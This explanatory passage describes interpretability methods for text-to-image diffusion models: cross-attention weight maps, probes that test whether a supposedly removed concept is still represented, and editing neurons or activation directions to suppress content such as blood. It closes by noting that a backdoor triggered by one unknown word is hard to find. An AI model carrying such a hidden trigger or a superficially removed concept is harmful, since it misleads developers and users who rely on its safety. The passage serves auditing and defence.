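$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

$Q$ comes from the noisy image, $K$ and $V$ come from the prompt, and $d$ is the number of values in each vector being compared. For each place in the image, the softmax turns its matches with the words into weights that add up to 1. If a place had matches of 2 and 0 with the words of a two-word prompt, the weights would be 88% and 12%. A map of these weights shows where in the picture a word such as "tiger" has the most influence. The map is less helpful for content the prompt never mentions, such as nudity in pictures from innocent prompts, because there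 is no word to trace it to.

A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, can look for such content more directly. Huang and colleagues used this technique for negated prompts, and it could also test whether a concept that a developer has "removed" is still represented inside the model. If the probe detects the concept, the removal was probably superficial. However, the probe can miss a concept that is still there in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

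Finding information in a network doesn't prove that the network uses it, as the dispute over planetary orbits showed. The stronger test is to change the network's internal activity and see whether the picture changes. Lei and colleagues mention methods that edit individual neurons or find a direction in that activity corresponding to a type of content. If suppressing a direction removes blood from the pictures and changes nothing else, that direction helps produce the blood.

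These methods work best when the researcher already knows what to look for. Chu and colleagues had a clue because the dots on the roof reappeared in an image reconstructed from a map that didn't show them. Without such a clue, a faint pattern in a gray area is easy to overlook, and a backdoor triggered by one unknown word is even harder to find.
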